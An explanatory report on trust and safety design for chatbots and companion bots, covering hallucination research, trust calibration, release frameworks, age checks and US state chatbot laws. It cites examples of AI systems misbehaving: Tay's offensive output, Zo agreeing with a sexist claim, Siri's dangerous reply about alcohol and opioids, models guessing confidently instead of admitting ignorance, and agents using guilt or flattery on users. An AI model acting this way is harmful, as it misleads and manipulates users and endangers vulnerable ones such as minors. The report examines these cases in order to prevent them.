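# Safety and trust design for conversational agents and socialbots

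## What conversational agents are and what it means to trust one

A conversational agent is a program that people use by talking or typing to it in ordinary language. Most current agents run on a language model, a system that has learned to generate text by training on a very large body of it. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based…* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) defines this newer kind of agent as software that uses such a model to produce and manage dialogue with users in real time. "Chatbot" is the everyday word for almost any agent that people type to, from the help window on an airline's website to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Amazon's Alexa is a voice assistant. People speak to it, usually through a speaker at home, and it answers aloud. An agent's operator is the company or body that offers it to the public.

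A socialbot is an agent designed for open-ended social conversation rather than a task such as booking a ticket. University teams built some of the best-known ones for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is a socialbot that maintains a relationship with one user over many conversations. Researchers who study social media instead use "socialbot" to mean an automated account that passes as a person. The difference matters for safety because these accounts work only if people don't realize they are automated, whereas someone chatting with an Alexa Prize system knows it is a machine.

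### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first famous chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. The program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword and returned a matching stock reply. A sentence containing "mother", for example, might prompt it to ask about the user's family, though nothing in the program represented a mother or a family. Weizenbaum presented ELIZA partly as a debunking exercise and expected it to lose its mystique once readers saw the rules, but many people who used it still believed it understood them.

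Similar scripts ran chatbots for decades. A.L.I.C.E., released in 1995, matched typed sentences against a much larger library of patterns, and Alaska Airlines put a scripted helper called Ask Jenn on its website in 2008. Siri and Alexa added speech recognition in the 2010s, though for years they mostly matched requests to a fixed list of tasks. When Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots in 2016, developers built 30,000 in six months. Scripted agents were often frustrating, but their operators could read every possible sentence in advance, and a question outside the script usually produced an obvious failure.

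Systems that run on language models have neither property. They became the main kind of conversational agent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. The following month, PPC Land reported that Alphabet said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

### Why a fluent reply can be false

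A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, given the conversation so far, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which engineers adjust the model until its output matches the patterns of a huge collection of text, and from post-training, which tunes it to give useful answers. The model learns grammar and tone very well because they recur millions of times in the pretraining text, but a particular stranger's birthday may appear there once or never. The model can still produce a date, and a wrong date comes in a sentence as well formed as the right one would. Many agents now search the web or work through intermediate steps before they answer, which helps, but they still generate the final wording in the same way.

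Such plausible falsehoods are usually called "hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three popular chatbots, asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

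Their explanation begins with a proof about pretraining. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now use the model as a judge: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test this judge on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

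rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's overall probabilities stray from those of the training text, and is normally small after pretraining. The reasoning is fairly simple. If the judge passes a false statement as valid, then the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice the weight it carries in the test. If the judge rejects true statements, a well-calibrated model must still spread about as much probability over the rejected region as the truth does, and when errors far outnumber valid statements most of that probability lands on errors. Birthdays are the clean case, with 364 wrong dates for every right one and no pattern to learn. For facts like these the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20 percent, one should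 expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of them wrong.

The proof does not make false answers inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the fact that models don't give this answer more often. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers who tune models to do well on these benchmarks therefore tune them to guess when they don't know. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

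AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has a penalty of this kind. Its score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones on its difficult questions (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By the firm's current figures, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67, answering 79 percent of questions correctly and about 12 percent incorrectly. That is a very large improvement in a year, but users who have seen a long run of correct answers have less reason to check the next one.

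### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on trust in machines borrows heavily from research on trust between people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trust therefore requires that something be at stake, and predictability alone is not enough. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they keep quiet.

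Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a company might trust a brilliant analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good for the person who is trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. A lack of any of these can undermine trust. A capable and principled mentor who has no attachment to a junior colleague may report the colleague's confessed mistakes for the good of the company. A kind mentor who does not understand the company may do damage by telling the wrong person. In this model, trust comes from the perception of these qualities, which can be mistaken.

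Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, so it is unclear how much of it applies to software. Researchers can test a chatbot's ability, but it is much less clear what its benevolence would consist of. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed work on pilots, ship crews and factory operators, and replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). This moves the question of benevolence from the machine to the people behind it. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, go further and suggest that people think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives the deploying organisation sets. The paper is a short argument with no new data, and its claim that those objectives rarely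 match users' well-being is stronger than its evidence. Still, an agent's trustworthiness depends on the objectives it serves as well as on its competence.

Lee and See called trust an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues had called it a willingness. Wisniewski et al. reconcile the two using the example of a car's navigation system. The driver's judgment that the system will probably get them there on time is the attitude, which can also be called perceived trustworthiness. The willingness to take its suggested route is trust in Mayer's sense. Taking the route is reliance, which is a behaviour.

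People usually rely more on systems they trust, but Lee and See give several reasons why trust and reliance can differ. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People who doubt a machine tend to rely on it more when they are also unsure of their own skill. Similarly, a student with ten minutes until a deadline may paste in a chatbot's answer without trusting it much. The number of answers users accept is therefore a poor measure of trust, and questionnaires about trust don't reliably predict what users will do.

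Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph of the user's trust against the system's capability. The area above the line is overtrust, which leads to over-reliance, where users accept wrong answers, and the area below it is distrust, which leads to under-reliance, where they reject right ones. In one case of over-reliance, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of under-reliance, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

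The right average level of trust is not enough, however. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A chatbot may be excellent at rewording a letter and poor at the bus timetable of a small town. A user who trusts it moderately for both trusts it too little with the letter and too much with the timetable.

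Some users seem to adjust their trust to the task. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about their use of ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used such systems, 49 percent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small drop and 31 percent a significant one. One participant described full trust where an error would not matter and perhaps 70 to 80 percent where the answer had to be right. That approach is sensible, but the survey relied on self-reports and could not show whether people caught the errors that mattered. Eighteen percent said they had never encountered a hallucination, though some of them may not have noticed one.

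### Social rules applied to machines

The best-known explanation of why people extend attitudes from human relationships to programs comes from Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford, who reported in 1994 that people are polite to computers. Their experiment drew on people's habit of judging someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for the verdict than when a third party does. A computer tutored each student, gave a test, marked it and praised its own teaching. Students then rated the computer on that same machine, on an identical machine elsewhere or on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other machine. The participants were experienced computer users who knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Nass et al. (1996) stated the wider claim, known as "computers are social actors", that the social rules of human interaction also apply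 to people's dealings with computers.

The original study had only ten people in each group, and its result for desktop computers has not held up. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original procedure with 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. She suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it. She also acknowledges that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a related revision of the theory, in which people with long experience of machines develop habits specific to machines and stop applying the ones they use with other people.

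Either way, the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer looks too strong, though people may still respond socially to chatbots. Both experiments deliberately removed human-like signals, even having the machine call itself "this computer", whereas current agents use the first person, sound sympathetic and sometimes have a voice. Ferrario and colleagues report a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust, though the effect varied considerably by type of cue and task. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) notes that users judge polite systems more trustworthy even though nothing social lies behind the politeness. These effects are modest on average, but they matter for safety because an operator can make an agent more polite without making its answers more accurate.

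### When more trust does harm

Suppose two chatbots answer questions about which common medicines are safe to take together. Agent A is warm, quick and definite, and 60% of its answers are right. Agent B is stiff, cites the patient leaflet and often sends people to a pharmacist, but when it does answer, it is right 95% of the time. Someone who tries both for an evening and can't check the answers could easily end up trusting A and distrusting B.

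Suppose A's designers give it a friendlier voice, and users then accept 80 percent of its answers instead of 50 percent, without getting any better at telling which ones are right. Over 1,000 answers, they accept 180 more right ones and 120 more wrong ones. The change does harm overall if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, which is plausible for answers about medicines. The same rise in acceptance for B would add 285 right answers and 15 wrong ones, but a trust survey could show the same gain for both.

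Lee and See advise designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommend showing users how the system has performed and what it is for, and they warn that a synthetic conversational partner can create false expectations. But Gulati and Oliver argue that disclosing a chatbot's error rates and limitations could lower users' trust, because part of that trust depends on not knowing about them. They did not measure this effect. If they are right, a designer whose only target is a higher trust score has a reason to leave out information that would help users decide when to check an answer.

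## Deciding what the agent is for, who may use it and whether to release it

An agent can be reliable at one task and dangerous at another, so nobody can judge whether to trust it until its operator has decided what it is for. The same language model can power a pizza chain's ordering bot and a support service for people with depression, but the support service needs tighter limits, trained staff on call and much better evidence before release. If the operator skips these decisions, the agent will try to answer whatever anyone types.

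Users often can't see the limits designers intended. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, quote a conversation from a 2018 study of voice assistants. A participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri replied that it had set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that it was fine to drink until ten, a mistake the researchers judged potentially fatal. Siri is a general assistant, not a medical adviser, but nothing in the exchange made that clear.

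### Purpose, users and hand-off

A useful statement of purpose is narrow enough to rule things out. A designer can tell from "takes and changes pizza orders" that election questions are out of bounds, but not from "helps customers", which fits almost any reply.

The operator then has to describe the people who will actually use the agent, who may not be the people it hopes for. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a RAND study in which 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Yanes also reports a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. The surveys cover different ages and products, so their results can't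 be combined into a single estimate. Still, if teenagers can open a product, its operator should expect some of them to talk to it about their feelings.

The audience also affects which replies do harm. Dinan and colleagues mention Alana, a socialbot that read out a news article saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead. Most adults would find this funny, but a six-year-old might not.

Forbidden uses include requests that no agent should satisfy, such as a request for encouragement to self-harm. They also include reasonable requests that this agent can't handle well, such as a question about drug doses put to a shop's help agent. Someone who asks about doses still needs an answer, so the specification should include where to refer them as well as an instruction to refuse.

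A hand-off passes the conversation from the agent to a human or a specialist service. The operator has to decide what triggers it, who receives it and what happens when nobody is on duty. The trigger might be a request for a person, a third failed attempt at the same question, or a subject such as a disputed bill. An operator that can't staff the hand-off should narrow the agent's purpose, because someone who asks for help at 2 a.m. and lands in a queue may be worse off than someone who went straight to another service.

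Operators can usually tell from conversation records whether they guessed wrong about an agent's purpose or users. If a third of a banking bot's conversations are about loneliness, for example, its specification does not match how people use it.

### Frameworks for deciding on release

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay in March 2016 and shut it down the same month because it produced offensive language. Microsoft's *Responsible bots*, published in November 2018, gave developers ten guidelines. Four of them are to state the bot's purpose and take special care where the consequences are serious, to tell people they are dealing with a bot, to hand over to a human when a conversation exceeds the bot's competence, and to respect cultural norms and guard against misuse. The other six concern reliability, fairness, privacy, data security, accessibility and accepting responsibility.

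Lili Cheng, then head of conversational AI at Microsoft, singled out bots that deal with employment, finances, physical health or mental well-being. She wrote that their developers should consider whether people need to be involved to provide judgement, expertise and empathy. The guidelines remain a sensible checklist, but their stated aim is a bot that builds trust in the company behind it, which is not quite the same as deserving trust. The ten headings also include no test for deciding against release.

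Dinan and colleagues centred their framework on whether to release a model, a decision faced by researchers who had trained open-ended chat models on large amounts of internet conversation. The researchers first write down the intended use and the unintended uses they can foresee, then do the same for the audience. Next they list the benefits and harms they expect and test the model for them. They consult people outside the project, including experts in the field and members of affected communities. Finally they set policies, such as limits on who gets access, decide what to tell users about the model, and arrange to use feedback to make improvements.

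The order matters because a team that has never imagined a user on painkillers won't test for one. Dinan and colleagues describe three kinds of harm to help teams imagine them. In the "instigator effect", the system produces harmful content itself, as Tay did. In the "yea-sayer effect", it goes along with harmful content from the user. For instance, when a user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's later bot Zo replied "Heck women:(". In the "impostor effect", the system gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation, as Siri did. Cleaner training data can reduce the instigator effect, but reducing the other two depends on recognising what is happening in the conversation.

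Dinan and colleagues also define safety as the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values, rather than as the absence of risk. On this view, an operator keeps reviewing the decision to release an agent. This is easier for a company that runs its own agent and can withdraw it quickly than for researchers whose model other people have already downloaded.

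Their framework draws on value-sensitive design, a method in which designers identify the human values a technology affects and consider them throughout the design process. Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents*, tried to turn this method into concrete principles. They started from the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which cover matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability but are too general to guide design directly. They analysed 87 papers, sorted the problems they found into 15 groups, interviewed eleven students and professionals, and asked experts to assess the resulting design principles.

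The main advantage of the interviews over a ready-made list is that users can raise concerns the company has missed. Eleven is a small number, though, and the method doesn't settle what to do when values conflict. Wambsganss and colleagues expected their principles to make agents seem more human and so improve the user's experience. New York's legislature has since decided that some human-like behaviour is unsafe for children.

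*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) objects that most safety work judges an agent's words in isolation, although the same words can be kind in one situation and insulting in another. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tells a user, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" A filter for toxic language would pass this message, but the user may well feel mocked. The paper also describes agents that use guilt to influence people ("Why are you ignoring me?") and small slights that add up over a long relationship. It proposes an ethics of respect instead, under which an agent should support people's need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued.

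This adds two questions to the planning stage: whether the agent may start a conversation, and what role it takes on. A callous remark is likely to hurt more when it comes from an agent that has acted as a friend. The argument is conceptual and relies partly on the early politeness experiments. Heyselaar could not reproduce their result for desktop computers, but the argument requires only the weaker claim that people can feel badly treated by something they know is a machine. A bigger problem is that respect is hard to test, because a remark that pleases one user may seem patronising to another.

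The largest operators now publish detailed rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions: OpenAI's rules override those of a business building on its models, and the business's instructions override the user's. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains the reasons for its rules at length. It lets businesses restrict what Claude does, but they cannot stop it from pointing users to emergency services when a life is at risk. These documents cover behaviour in far more detail than the 2018 guidelines did. But each model is used in many products, so a company that builds a homework helper on one still has to decide what the helper is for and who may use it.

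### Whether minors may use it

An operator can admit minors with extra protections, exclude them, or give every user the protections meant for minors. The first two options require age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age or age group.

The simplest way to find out a user's age is to ask, but teenagers can lie. New York therefore lets operators rely on a user's own statement only when the user claims to be a minor. This makes sense because few adults pretend to be minors.

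*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a method that California has chosen for apps. Operating systems must collect the user's age when someone sets up an account, and then send apps one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The chatbot's operator receives only the age group, so the user loses little privacy. However, the age group is only as accurate as the age someone entered, and it can be wrong on a shared family tablet. It may also be missing when people open a chatbot in a web browser. For those cases, California's proposed regulations would accept an age estimate from a facial scan, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

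Checking identity documents is more accurate than estimating age from a face, but it can link a real name to very personal conversations, and some people don't have the documents. Facial estimates are least useful for people close to 18, the legal age limit.

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, including 100,000 minors, and its age-estimation system catches 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. The system misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults, a third of everyone it flags. The operator could make the system stricter, so that it catches 98 percent of minors but flags 15 percent of adults. It would then miss only 2,000 minors but flag 135,000 adults, more than the number of minors on the service. Each flagged adult has to accept the children's version or provide more evidence of age, so catching more minors means collecting more documents and face scans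 from adults. The operator can learn from complaints and appeals how many adults it has wrongly flagged, but not how many minors it has missed, because those minors have no reason to complain.

Exclusion gives teenagers the strongest reason to lie about their age, and those who get through use the adult version with no protection. It can still appeal to companies. Eichen and Leong point out that, under Adam's Law, an operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, while one that admits them must also carry out risk assessments, provide parental controls and, in many cases, pay for audits. Character.AI, which runs one of the most popular companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025.

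Parental controls let families make different choices, but they only help children whose parents use them. They also reduce teenagers' privacy, which matters most when a teenager has good reason not to confide in a parent. Under Adam's Law, operators must not notify a parent about a suicide risk if doing so could seriously endanger the child, but that danger is difficult to judge from a chat.

Giving everyone the child protections covers every minor without requiring age checks, but adults lose features such as memory or unlimited use unless they prove their age. That loss is small for a spelling tutor and large for a companion chatbot.

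### What the law requires

Congress has passed little AI regulation, so US states have written their own chatbot laws, many in response to teenagers' deaths and the lawsuits that followed. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 laws that states had passed by the start of September 2026. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force by then, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

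All 12 laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system. They also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, usually including reasonable measures to block sexual content and prevent emotional manipulation.

The differences matter for anyone releasing one product nationwide. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time, but those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Hawaii's is the only one without an exception for business or other narrow uses. In most states, the duties towards minors apply when the operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, whereas Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate age. Connecticut forbids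 offering a bot to minors if its operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. This standard is demanding because language models are capable of many interactions that they rarely produce.

California and New York have since gone further. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its protections for minors, which included a reminder every three hours to take a break, applied only when an operator knew that the user was a minor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026 to replace those protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October. The table below compares the text of Adam's Law from CalMatters (2026) with that of S9051B from New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

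| | California: Adam's Law | New York: S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Almost any that give ongoing, adaptive replies |
| Age | Determine each user's age or protect everyone | Barred features only for users whom an age check shows to be adults |
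| Memory of earlier chats | Off by default, with special rules from age 16 | No use of health or personal information from earlier sessions |
| Time limits | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Praise | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Before release | Documented risk assessment | None |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; children who suffer harm can also sue | Up to $25,000 per violation, in cases brought by the attorney general |

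California's law mainly sets procedures. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of physical, financial and psychological harm, intrusion on privacy, and discrimination. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. Independent audits begin by 2029, though operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

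On its face, the text repeals the old protections for known minors in January 2027, but most of their replacements do not start until July. An operator would be unwise to treat those six months as free of obligations, since the general duty to have a suicide and self-harm protocol continues throughout.

New York's law instead bars twelve kinds of feature, including sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, but also personal opinions, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The criticism seems fair, since a tutoring bot that tells a pupil "good work" might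 or might not be flattering them. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck suggests that other states could copy either approach when their legislatures return next year.

Rules outside the United States are less specific to companion chatbots. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Italy has required parental consent for under-14s to use AI since October 2025. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion-chatbot services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children.

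### Whether age checks and bans protect children

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for regulation but does not support these laws. She argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed on social media. In her view, universal age checks force chatbots to collect more personal information, and bans cut children off from useful tools. She proposes that operating systems offer an optional "child flag". Parents would turn it on once per device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. She also proposes better parental controls.

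The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* makes a related objection to an earlier version of New York's bill, which the group expected to cover educational and research tools. Newsom made a similar argument in October 2025, when he vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064. His message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, said that children can't prepare for a future full of AI if the state prevents them from using it. Adam's Law was the follow-up he had promised. Industry groups still opposed it, citing burdensome requirements and the cost to startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

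Supporters reply that the laws restrict features and leave the chatbots available. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the New York bill as a ban on offering minors features such as simulated companionship. A chatbot can explain quadratic equations without simulating friendship. This is a good answer to the charge that the laws ban chatbots for children, provided that operators remove the features instead of shutting teenagers out.

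This answer is weaker on age checks. In New York, operators can avoid them only by removing the barred features for adults too, and in California only by giving adults the child protections. But Ambrose's flag would not protect children whose parents never turn it on, and they may need protection most. California's device signal is fairly close to her proposal, except that it is compulsory. Nobody yet has good evidence on which approach prevents more harm, because most of these laws have not taken effect.

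### A specification for a homework helper

Suppose a company wants to offer a homework helper to pupils aged 13 to 17 in California and New York. In a small trial, a fifth of evening conversations drift from schoolwork to loneliness, boredom or quarrels with friends.

If the company restricted the agent to schoolwork, it might qualify for New York's exemption for tools that provide only research or technical assistance and can't respond on other topics. But a pupil who typed "nobody at school talks to me" would then get a refusal or a change of subject, which Alberts and colleagues list as a way of seeming dismissive. The company decides to permit brief everyday conversation without letting the agent build a relationship. It assumes that both laws apply in full and writes the following page.

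| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain maths, science and English homework one step at a time. Do not write work for pupils to hand in. |
| Likely users | Pupils working alone in the evening, some of whom want company. Some will be under 13 and some will be adults. |
| Personal conversation | Reply briefly and kindly when a pupil raises something personal, and suggest a trusted adult or friend to talk to. Never start such a conversation. |
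| Forbidden | Medical or psychological diagnosis; romantic or sexual talk; claims to be human, a teacher or a friend; flattery; requests to keep secrets or come back soon. |
| Memory | Keep a list of completed exercises. Start each session with no record of earlier conversations. |
| Hand-off | Offer a human tutor from 4 to 9 p.m. after two failed explanations or on request. At other times, say that a tutor will reply the next day. Start the crisis protocol at any hour if there is a sign of self-harm. |
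| Age | Give everyone the child version. Ask nobody for identification or a face scan. |
| Limits | One hour per session, two hours per day, no notifications. |
| Release | Teachers and a child psychologist review the risk assessment. The agent meets written targets for correct answers and for crisis tests. One named manager can stop the launch. |
| Review | Each month, check complaints, late-night use and the share of conversations with no schoolwork. Reconsider the purpose if that share passes 25 percent. |

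Giving everyone the child version has little downside here, because few adults need a homework helper for more than two hours a day. But it means the company can't tell an 11-year-old from a 17-year-old, so the agent's replies have to suit both.

The memory rule was harder to write. Adam's Law allows a chatbot to use past information that is necessary for a child's safety, but New York's law has no such exception. In New York, if a pupil mentions self-harm on Monday, the agent can't use this in Tuesday's session, even to ask whether the pupil got help, so the company has to make sure the pupil reaches a person on Monday. Even the list of completed exercises carries some legal risk, because New York bars the use of "matters personal to the user" from earlier sessions and doesn't define the phrase. The company should ask a lawyer whether a record of failed algebra exercises counts.

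The 25 percent threshold is a judgement, and another company might reasonably choose 15 or 30. It is useful because it is written down before launch, when nobody has usage figures to defend. If the share keeps rising, the company has in practice built a companion chatbot. It should then either narrow the product or repeat the whole release decision with companionship as a stated purpose, including the cost of the staff it would need.

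## Choosing a personality and telling users they are talking to a machine

A homework helper that must not claim to be a human, a teacher or a friend still needs a way of speaking. Its designers have to decide whether it has a name, how warmly it greets a pupil, and whether it can write "I'm sorry to hear that". These choices form its persona and influence anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine. The more an agent resembles a person, the more it matters when and how its operator tells users it is a machine.

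### What makes an agent seem human

Users seem to pay more attention to the conversation itself than to the name and picture that designers often begin with. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes and then said what had made it seem human or not. About 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 percent how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5 percent its speed. Fewer than 0.5 percent brought up consciousness, although 75 percent had rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire. Rating scales may therefore produce beliefs that users would not have expressed on their own.

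A second experiment tested different chatbot designs with 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a human name and emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, showed warmth and asked social questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and stuck to the task. On a five-point scale, people rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least, but no more intelligent or competent. It did not raise trust across the whole sample, measured either by a survey or by a game played for money. Trust and engagement rose in some countries and fell in others. These country results are exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, but they are a good reason to test a persona in every market where it will appear.

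These results fit fairly well with the small average effect in Klein's 2025 meta-analysis. Ferrario and colleagues report that Klein included unpublished experiments, which makes the average less likely to reflect only the positive results that journals tend to publish. The effect depended partly on how structured the conversation was. The effect of one cue can also depend on the others present. In *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, nonverbal cues such as emojis made an agent seem less human on their own, but more human when the agent also had verbal cues or a human identity.

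*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the effects of warmth and competence separately. The 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. They discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, the researchers used prompts to set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. The table shows how much the average rating rose when each quality went from minimal to maximal.

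| Quality | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant effect |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Nearly all the gains came between the minimal and medium settings, so an operator has little reason to make an agent as warm as possible. However, the researchers prompted the agent to use a competent style and measured trust through ratings, so the result shows that people trust an agent that sounds capable, though such an agent can still be wrong.

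Kadambi and colleagues also warn that friendliness without competence makes a chatbot seem less human and more frustrating, but their statistics give little support to this. They found no significant interaction between warmth and competence, and warmth reduced frustration on average.

UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* describes three experiments by Castiello and colleagues, each with roughly 100 participants. Participants chatted briefly with two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 that had different psychological profiles, and they tended to feel closer to the version whose profile resembled their own. An agent that adapts its personality to each user could therefore make people feel closer to it without becoming more useful.

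### Voice and gender

Most listeners will hear a voice assistant as a man or a woman. In 1997, Nass, Moon and Green gave people the same tutoring material in male and female computer voices. Participants rated the female voice as the better teacher on love and relationships and the male voice as the better teacher on computers. The study is old and small, and other effects from the same research programme have faded as people got used to computers. But it shows how the choice of voice could affect how much users trust an answer, even when the wording is the same.

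The other concern is how an assistant's voice affects attitudes toward women. *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 UNESCO report named after Siri's former reply to a sexist insult, argued that obliging assistants with female voices by default reinforce the idea that women should serve and put up with abuse. In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri by default and began asking them to choose a voice. Ferrario and colleagues found similar worries about stereotypes and harassment in the recent literature, along with concern that standard human-like designs may exclude neurodivergent users.

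Asking users to choose a voice is easy to implement and avoids setting a default, though many may still pick a stereotypical voice. Designers have also built voices pitched between typical male and female ranges, but listeners may assign them a gender anyway. Whatever the voice, an operator can at least make sure the agent doesn't answer insults by flirting or apologising.

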